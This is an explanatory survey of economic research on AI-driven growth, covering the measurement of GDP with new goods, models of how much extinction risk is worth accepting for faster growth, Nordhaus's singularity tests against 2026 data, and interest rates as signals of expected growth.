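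Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, list conditions under which growth continues while labour's share declines. Automation must be technically possible in every sector, the production of robot services must be able to replicate itself, and some households must be patient enough. Demand must also become homothetic, or at least neutral, in the long run. Homothetic demand means people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Without that condition, spending may keep shifting towards sectors that machines have transformed less.

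### How new goods can slow measured growth

Shifts in spending also affect how statisticians measure growth. An economy produces millions of goods, and adding them up requires weights. Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of all their quantities, weighted by each good's current share of spending:

real growth = sum of (spending share × growth of quantity).

Statisticians update the spending shares as prices change and link the yearly growth rates together, a method called chain-weighting. If they used fixed 1970s prices instead, they would value the transistors in a single modern computer at far more than anyone would pay for them now.

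Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that chain-weighted growth can become almost completely detached from technological progress when demand is not homothetic. A small example shows why. Suppose machines produce everything, and utility is log(x) + z, where x is the quantity of old goods and z the quantity of a newly invented one. Measure prices in units of the new good. People then always spend exactly one unit on old goods, because the value of another old good falls in proportion to the number they already have. If they also buy 49 units of the new good, old goods make up 2 percent of spending. Now let the quantity of old goods grow by 100 percent a year while that of the new good stays the same. Measured growth is

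0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2 percent a year.

If nobody had invented the new good, it would be 100 percent. People are better off with the new good, since they could have chosen not to buy it. The slowdown resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it can happen even if machines can do every task.

With logarithmic utility, old goods keep their 2 percent share of spending, so measured growth would still accelerate if their growth did. Satiation removes this link. In one of Trammell's examples, the quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year and that of string quartets, which are invented later, grows by 1 percent. The utility people can get from each is limited. As food loses its marginal value, almost all spending moves to quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the quartets then disappeared, measured GDP would fall below the level it would have reached had they never existed,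 even though people would have the same food in both cases. Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which consumption changed as well as on what people can consume now.

### A singularity in every good with steady GDP growth

Trammell also constructs an economy in which every good goes through a finite-time singularity while measured growth never changes. New goods are available in an endless sequence, and each becomes free and unlimited at its own date. When the time left until that date is i, one unit of spending buys 1/i units of the good, so the quantity it buys rises hyperbolically. The utility from x units of any one good is 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1.

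With a suitably chosen budget, people buy −log i units of a good that will become free in i periods if i is less than 1, and none otherwise. The good's share of spending is −4i·log i, and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i·log i). As i approaches zero, the growth rate goes to infinity and the spending share goes to zero, but their product is always 4. Adding up over all the goods that people buy gives growth of 4 per period forever, or 2 percent a year if a period lasts 200 years.

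Books work a little like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so people spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which inventors introduce a constant number of new goods each period. In this model, measured GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

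These examples prove that explosive technology is compatible with constant measured growth, but they don't show that the combination is likely. It requires new goods to keep growing more slowly than old ones, or old ones to lose spending share fast enough. Semiconductors, however, are a recent invention and have grown much faster than musical performances. Trammell suggests that new goods might grow more slowly because research is spread across more goods, and because people learn less from producing something they still make in small quantities. Full automation weakens the first reason, because machines would also multiply the amount of research.

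Trammell himself takes the case for explosive GDP growth seriously. Some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so the physical limit on how fast robots could replicate themselves is probably higher still. Machines that did everything people do at 100 times the speed could also fit a thousand years of economic history into ten, including the invention of new goods. But some research may not speed up that much, and machines may change what gets invented as well as how fast.

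His estimates are therefore wide. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before its growth rate rises more than tenfold. If full automation occurs without such a limit, his 25th and 75th percentiles for peak growth are 10 times and a trillion times today's rate. Together, these figures imply about even odds that measured growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

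New goods also change how much a given growth rate of consumption improves people's lives. Instead of real GDP, Trammell and Jones use the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death, which reflects how much they value the rest of their lives. They estimate that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations based on consumption give roughly a doubling. They attribute the difference to new and better goods. But the estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method shows lifetime utility falling by more than half.

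## What infinite consumption would be worth

Infinite consumption has only finite value if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. Suppose η, which measures how quickly this happens, is constant. If η is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption goes to infinity, and economists call it bounded. If η equals 1, utility is logarithmic and rises slowly but without limit, and it rises faster still if η is below 1.

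The height of the ceiling did not matter for saving, because adding a constant to utility at every date leaves the Euler equation unchanged. It matters once people compare being richer with being dead. Set the utility of death at zero, measure consumption c as a multiple of today's American average, and let ū be the constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c when η is 1.

If η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c rises, so ū is the ceiling.

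In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets ū from the value people place on their lives. A typical American estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times average consumption. Since marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption, a year of life today has a utility of 6. With η = 2, ū is therefore 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c.

| Consumption relative to today | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
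|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |

With η at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption covers 90 percent of the distance from today's utility to the ceiling. Another tenfold rise covers 90 percent of what remains. Raising consumption from 100 times today's level to infinity adds 0.01 to utility, less than 0.2 percent of the utility of a year at today's consumption.

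### How long to run a dangerous technology

In a 2024 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, an AI system raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors' consumption stays constant afterwards.

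Running the system for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. People should therefore keep running it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent). The value of a year of life, relative to a year's consumption, is u(c)/[c·u′(c)], where u(c) is the utility of consumption c and u′(c) is marginal utility. This ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because each unit of consumption they would give up matters less to them.

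With log utility, the value of a year is 6 + log c. People stop when this value reaches 10, which happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, with a total extinction risk of one in three. With η at 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent, so people stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. With η at 3, they stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

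If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people should stop when a year of life is worth 5 times a year's consumption. It is already worth 6 times, so they should never start, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the example shows how sensitive the answer is to them.

The answer also depends on how much the person deciding consumes. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and would start the system even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their own consumption, and would not start it at a 1 percent yearly risk.

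Jones's first model assumes no growth without AI, which makes gambling on AI look better than it is. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds growth of 2 percent a year while the AI is off and lets the risk arrive gradually. In the case where these changes matter most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### The highest risk worth taking for a singularity

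Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and allows consumption to become infinite. A planner adds up the utility of everyone alive and makes a one-time choice between 2 percent annual growth without AI and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Mortality is 1 percent a year, and time preference exceeds the birth rate by 1 percent, so the planner effectively discounts the future by 2 percent a year.

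With η at 2, living at the ceiling forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Under ordinary growth, the shortfall from the ceiling starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year. After discounting, it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With 10 percent growth the shortfall adds up to only 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The highest acceptable risks are therefore

1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and

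1 − 325/350 = 7.1 percent for infinite consumption.

Ordinary growth already provides 93 percent of the value of infinite consumption, so the planner has little to gain and almost everything to lose. Jones calculates these cutoffs for other values of η, and for an AI that also halves mortality:

| | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
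|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Utility has a ceiling even in the first row, but it is 106, compared with a utility of 6 today. A planner with bounded utility can therefore accept enormous risks if the ceiling is high enough. If η is 1 or less, a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes an η above 1. Most estimates of the EIS are below 1, which also supports an η above 1, although these estimates come from ordinary levels of consumption.

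The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds much lower cutoffs. It compares annual growth of 1.75 percent with 30 percent, at a discount rate of 3 percent. The planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction with log utility, but only 0.28 percent when η is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent when η is 2.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs differ from Jones's mostly because of the value of life. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With log utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 times a year's consumption, close to Jones's figure. But that rises to about 430 times when η is 1.5 and 47,000 times when η is 2. Nobody pays anything like that for safety, so Jones's cutoffs are more credible when η is above 1.

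Both papers still find that a higher η makes the planner far more cautious. They also find that when η is 2, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk for the sake of growth, because ordinary growth eventually comes close to the ceiling too.

### Why longer lives change the answer

When η is 2, halving mortality raises the highest risk the planner would accept for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 29 percent. Nearly all of this increase comes from longer life. If mortality halved and growth stayed at 2 percent, the planner would accept a risk of 26 percent.

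More consumption in a year that someone would have lived anyway can add at most 1 unit of utility, raising it from 6 to 7. An extra year of life adds all 6 or 7 units. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, and neither is limited by the ceiling on utility from consumption.

Population growth accounts for part of the result. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones replies with an example in which the number of births per year is fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The result therefore doesn't require endless population growth, but the planner still counts the larger population as a benefit.

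A second difficulty is that Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that extinction is worse, because people can partly or fully make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. If people care about their descendants like this, lower mortality is worth less relative to survival of the species, and the cutoffs near 30 percent are too high.

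### People who do not exist yet

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whose lives count. Jones considers a planner who discounts the future much less, with time preference 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. For a singularity with η at 2, this lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. This is mainly because there would be many more people, with population growth almost canceling the planner's impatience and making the total utility of future people enormous.

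The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar figure by the opposite route. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

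(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

The cutoff is 97 percent if a year of life has the same value whether it comes next or a thousand years from now. With the 3 percent discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the cutoff falls to about 44 percent. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Without discounting, this would lower the cutoff only to about 93 percent.

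The comparison is also between launching now and never launching. When the initial risk is substantial and waiting makes the technology safer, Bostrom usually finds that a delay is worthwhile, though often only for a few years. His calculation gives no weight to people born later, whose interests he leaves for future work. It can show why people alive today might want to take a large risk, but not that the risk is acceptable for humanity as a whole.

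### New goods could raise the ceiling

Treating the ceiling on utility as fixed means assuming that the list of goods stays the same. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class person today is probably better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

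In Trammell's model, people spread their spending equally over V different kinds of goods, and each kind has its own ceiling. With η at 2, total utility is

V·(1 − V/c).

If V stays fixed, utility cannot exceed V. If V and consumption both double, utility doubles, so growth in both can raise welfare without limit. Only goods that are truly different raise the ceiling. A loaf of bread twice as large does not, because people could already buy two loaves.

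New goods can change Jones's cutoffs greatly. If a successful gamble brings infinite consumption and enough new goods to raise the ceiling from 7 to 14, the total value of success is 700 instead of 350, and the planner accepts a risk of 54 percent. But if people would have gained the same 7 extra units a year without the gamble, the cutoff falls to 3.6 percent, since extinction would destroy more. The planner therefore accepts a large risk only if AI brings new goods that would otherwise arrive much later or not at all, and not just infinite quantities of existing goods.

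### Attitudes to risk and to waiting

In all these calculations, η determines how readily people postpone consumption, as it does in the Euler equation. *Why wait?* (2026) shows that η also equals relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant people are to gamble with a share of their resources. But people who save for a richer future are not necessarily willing to gamble with their lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows how willingness to postpone consumption relates to willingness to accept extinction risk.

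Trammell says that people behave as if η were high when they choose between safe and risky investments, and low when they decide how much to save. He suggests that new goods could explain some of this gap. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the return on saving exceeds impatience by 4 percentage points, so that η appears to be 2. If the range of goods grows by 1 percent a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1 percent, and the true η is 4. With η at 4 and no further new goods, Jones's cutoff for a singularity would be 1.3 percent instead of 7.1 percent.

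Economists can also separate the two attitudes directly, with what they call Epstein–Zin preferences. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) uses them for uncertain climate damage. Slightly simplified, the value V of a consumption path is

V = [ρ·c^(1−η) + (1 − ρ)·M^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

Here V no longer stands for the variety of goods, and M is the certain future that people consider as good as the risky one they face:

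M = [average of (next year's V)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)).

The parameter γ is risk aversion, and η now measures only the attitude to timing. If the two are equal, the standard model returns.

If γ is 2, the formula values a gamble that brings extinction with probability p and infinite consumption otherwise at M = D/p, where D is the small positive value assigned to extinction. The gamble is worth taking only if p is below D divided by the value of ordinary growth. People who consider extinction as bad as living forever on a twentieth of their ordinary consumption should therefore refuse any risk above 5 percent. This holds even if η is below 1, when the standard model would justify any risk short of certainty.

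However, if D is zero, the same people refuse even the smallest risk, so the result depends on the value of D, which is very hard to choose. *Optimal post-retirement investment under longevity risk in collective funds* (2024) raises another problem. Risk-averse savers with Epstein–Zin preferences who may die at any time prefer to consume early rather than have a steady retirement income, which does not fit the usual meaning of risk aversion.

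### Paying to reduce the risk

People may be able to make AI safer instead of just accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his main case, η is 2 and there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending rate to 29.5 percent of GDP.

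Jones chose the effectiveness of spending instead of estimating it, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, without appeal to distant generations, justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

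Growiec and Prettner's work on impatience seems to suggest the opposite. They find that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their reason to invest in preventing extinction. In Jones's model, doubling the initial risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the best share to spend on AI safety from 15.8 to 23.2 percent. The two results are compatible because Jones's planner can remove part of the added risk. An added risk that nobody could reduce would only make the future less valuable, and so lower the amount worth spending on AI safety.

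## What the growth record shows

American output per person has grown at a steady rate since 1870, but the world economy's growth has accelerated over millennia. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The growth rate of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Extending that pattern predicts 30 percent growth within a few decades, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Whether that prediction is reasonable depends on what caused the acceleration and whether the cause still operates.

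### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer proposed an explanation that combines Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until people can barely feed themselves with the idea that a larger population produces more inventors. Everyone can benefit from an invention at once, so a larger population gets more new technology without having to divide it up.

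Let L be the population, W the fixed supply of land and φ the share of income that landowners receive. Leaving out capital, output is

Y = A·L^(1−φ)·W^φ.

When technology improves, income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income is back where it started. Income per person is A·(W/L)^φ, so keeping it constant makes L proportional to A^(1/φ), and the population grows at g/φ. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, g is proportional to L. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population itself, and

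dL/dt ∝ L².

This is the blow-up equation with p = 2, so population becomes infinite at a finite date while income per person stays at the same low level.

In this model every doubling takes half as long as the previous one. The population figures in Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fit that prediction loosely until the 1970s. The world had 1 billion people in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, so the two doublings took 123 and 47 years. The next doubling, to 8 billion, should have taken about 23 years, but the population was only 6 billion in 1999.

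Kremer also compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This comparison supports the mechanism more directly than a fitted curve does, although four regions are a small sample and they also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

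Kremer's simplest version assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If they do, g is proportional to A^(−β)·L^λ, as in the semi-endogenous models. Since A is proportional to L^φ, where φ is landowners' share of income, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(λ−φβ). Population growth therefore accelerates whenever research returns, λ/β, exceed φ. If research returns are one third, the lower estimate for the modern American economy, this only requires landowners to receive less than a third of income. Roodman likewise finds that falling returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth.

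### Fitting a curve to thousands of years

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead slowed to about 1 percent a year by 2019.

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with newer population figures, estimates of world output since year 0, and share prices since 1790. They put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus 10 years, but that range understates the uncertainty. A simple power law gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones share index. When they fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, each fit reproduced the acceleration of population, though the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse. Many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added oscillations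 that speed up as the singularity approaches. The resulting curves follow the ups and downs of the data more closely, but extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

They took the singularity to mean an abrupt change to a different pattern of growth, not an infinite population. They noted that population growth had already peaked at 2.1 percent a year around 1970, some 80 years before their date for the singularity, and took this as a sign that the change had begun. On that reading, faster growth before 1970 and slower growth afterwards both support the theory, so it is hard to test the date against later population figures.

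Roodman's model is statistically much more careful. Roughly, it sets

growth rate of world output = c·Y^B + a constant + a random shock,

where c is a positive constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. In an ordinary curve fit, each deviation from the curve is a separate error. In Roodman's model a shock changes everything that follows, as when an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. With data back to 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That corresponds to a p of 1.55, well above the threshold of 1. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

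That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and recent growth casts doubt on the equation. Under the simple blow-up formula, a singularity in 2047 with p at 1.55 requires growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* says that slow periods tend to be followed by more slow growth, which Roodman's model leaves out by treating shocks as independent. The commenter guesses that accounting for this would delay the singularity by at least 20 to 40 years.

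Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In his view, it could expand greatly, or it could collapse if it ruins a resource it depends on.

Estimates of output and population in the distant past are rough, but they do show that growth used to be much slower. Two percent growth for 2,000 years would have multiplied output more than 10^17-fold, and no plausible error in the early data could hide that. The data are not good enough to show which equation growth followed, and models that agree about the past make very different forecasts. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, has the same feedback between people and ideas but produces double-exponential paths, a Type I explosion. In 2000, Hanson fitted two million years of output with a sum of ordinary exponentials, in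 which growth jumps from one steady rate to a much higher one. He projected that after the next jump, output would double within days.

### How falling birth rates broke the feedback

Davidson gives the standard explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. In about 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra inventors. Growth in output per person in those countries settled at around 2 percent a year. The number of researchers kept rising, but only fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

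This explanation accounts for the end of the acceleration better than for the steady growth that followed. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same rate. If population growth alone set the pace of technology, growth in output per person should have slowed too. It held steady partly because a growing share of people became researchers and because American firms use ideas from the whole world. Neither can continue indefinitely, and Davidson considers stagnation during this century highly plausible.

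He also considers growth above 30 percent a year plausible, because machines could take the place of the missing people and restore the feedback. But the historical record cannot show whether this new feedback would be strong enough, because it would depend on the loop gain Γ rather than on births and land. The record does show that a feedback between output and ideas can accelerate growth for thousands of years and can stop when one of its links breaks.

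For near-term forecasts, Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth of the past 150 years, since those data are recent and reliable. The longer record counts for more in longer-term forecasts. In the most thorough survey he found, every expert was at least 90 percent confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI.

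### Nordhaus's tests and the figures for 2026

Long-run curves are little help in detecting a growth explosion as it begins. Nordhaus devised six tests to do this, based on his model in which information capital replaces other inputs, and published the final version in 2021. The data and conclusions below come from his 2017 revision, where he applies the same tests to American data up to about 2015.

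The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of the tests along with other indicators, and rates each by comparing recent data with its usual range of variation.

| What should happen before an explosion | Nordhaus's verdict | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (ε above 1) | Ambiguous | Not rated |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
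| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not rated |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity elsewhere | Negative | Not rated |

On the first test, Nordhaus found that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was close to 1, but the data were too weak to show whether it was above or below 1. Information capital seemed to replace other inputs more easily, though this may not be true of computer equipment since 2000. The Stanford team leaves this test out because nobody produces consistent, up-to-date estimates.

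Productivity growth is the most direct test. Total productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, was fastest in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. The latest official figures instead measure output per hour, which also rises when firms give workers more equipment. In nonfarm business, it rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

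The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, after 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. One strong quarter is little evidence of the trend. Since the end of 2019 output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In manufacturing, where machines would have to start building machines, it has grown by just 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

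A slow acceleration would take a long time to show up in such data. In Jones and Tonetti's more cautious projection, income growth rises from 2.0 to 2.5 percent over about 40 years. The revision from 2.1 to 2.4 percent is more than half the size of that rise.

Capital's share of income gives the clearest positive result. In Nordhaus's simulation, output growth passes 20 percent a year, his definition of a singularity, once capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000, a rate that would take it to 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) reports that labour's share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At that average pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2104, so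 11 more years of data have barely changed the projected date.

A broader measure shows the same thing. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that workers together now receive less than half of GDP for the first time since 1929.

It is hard to know how much automation has contributed to the fall in the labour share. The decline began two decades before today's AI systems, and measured capital income includes rents, depreciation and profits from market power. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but a shift in pricing or demand could also produce such a rise. An explosion would require the labour share to fall, but these other possible causes make the fall weak evidence that one is coming.

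Nordhaus found that the overall ratio of capital to output had drifted down since 1960, whereas his model predicts an accelerating rise. The Stanford team drops this test because the prediction is ambiguous. In the AK model with improving technology, each machine produces more every year, so the ratio falls. A falling ratio therefore should not count against an explosion.

The evidence on information capital has become somewhat more favourable to singularity models. When Nordhaus wrote, software and other intellectual property were growing as a share of the capital stock, but the share of computers and similar equipment had fallen. Extending the trend up to 2012, he estimated that information capital would need more than a century to dominate. By July 2026, information-processing equipment had regained the share of all business equipment that it held in the early 2000s, and software and research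 were still growing relative to other assets.

These shares are hard to interpret because they are measured at current prices. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, so the quantity of computing could multiply while its share of the capital stock fell. A rising share could mean that firms are installing capacity faster than prices fall, or that chips have become more expensive. The Stanford indicators include no prices, so they cannot distinguish between the two. An early draft of Nordhaus's paper included a price test for whether capital in general was becoming very cheap. Outside computing, capital's cost was falling only slowly.

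His last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss much of the progress in computing. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the firms that use them would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs, and productivity would accelerate in industries outside information technology. There had been no broad acceleration in those industries up to 2014. The test misses free services that people use at home, because these are not inputs to another industry.

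Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and the Stanford team sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four mild and six neutral. The team compares recent values with each indicator's trend level in 2010 instead of extending the trend, so an old trend can eventually be rated "strong" just by continuing. For capital's share, the rating shows that the rise has lasted but doesn't show that it has sped up.

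### Faster AI research without faster GDP growth

AI can speed up AI research well before growth in the whole economy changes. Reports from AI engineers suggest this is already happening, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the feedback loop of AI improving AI sustains itself yet.

The feedback models predict faster research in the early stages of an explosion, but they also predict it if the loop gain is below 1 and the speed-up later fades.

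Neither case requires GDP to have accelerated yet. National accounts generally value a company's own research at what it costs. If the company makes twice as much progress with the same budget, GDP that year does not change. The gain appears only after the company releases a better model and other firms use it to produce more.

AI is a small part of the economy. If AI services make up 1 percent of GDP and their growth rate jumps from 50 to 100 percent a year, GDP growth rises by only half a percentage point. As Nordhaus put it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". Food, buildings and transport also need labour, energy and materials, which may limit growth.

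Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence against a feedback loop within AI research, but much stronger evidence that machines have not yet taken over a large part of production. One of the Stanford indicators is meant to detect the beginning of that change in electronics, the industry that makes AI's hardware. It measures the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, added up across the supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. As of July 2026, the share was flat or falling slightly.

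## What interest rates and share prices reveal about expected growth

GDP figures describe growth that has already happened, but the price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect over the coming decades. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should then be higher. The Euler equation, rearranged as before, gives

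real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption per person

A risk of human extinction should raise rates too, because savings are useless to people who don't live to spend them. A yearly risk of 1 percent has the same effect as an extra percentage point of impatience. With ρ at 1 percent, the formula gives these real rates:

| What savers expect | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent growth | 3% | 5% |
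| 2 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction | 4% | 6% |
| 20 percent growth | 21% | 41% |
| 2 percent growth for 20 years, then 20 percent for 10 years (rate on a 30-year bond) | 9% | 17% |

The last row shows why long-term bonds are useful for this test. If savers were sure that growth would take off in 20 years, the 30-year rate would already be far above normal.

The effect is much smaller if savers think an explosion is possible but not certain. If they give the last row a 10 percent chance and otherwise expect 2 percent growth, the 30-year rate rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. An extra dollar is worth very little in the explosive future, so a 10 percent chance of it lowers the value of a 30-year bond by at most 10 percent, which is spread over 30 years. A 50 percent chance raises the rate by only about 2 percentage points.

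Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates, because people save more in case growth is low. In the standard formula, the reduction is half of η² times the variance of growth. If η is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, rates fall by 2 percentage points.

### Whether rates follow expected growth

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real interest rates to forecast transformative AI, which it defines as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. The proposal works only if rates respond to expected growth, and several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between the two.

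Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement. Most of those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, and such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation. For a larger sample, they took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted professional inflation forecasts from surveys that cover 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk that governments would default.

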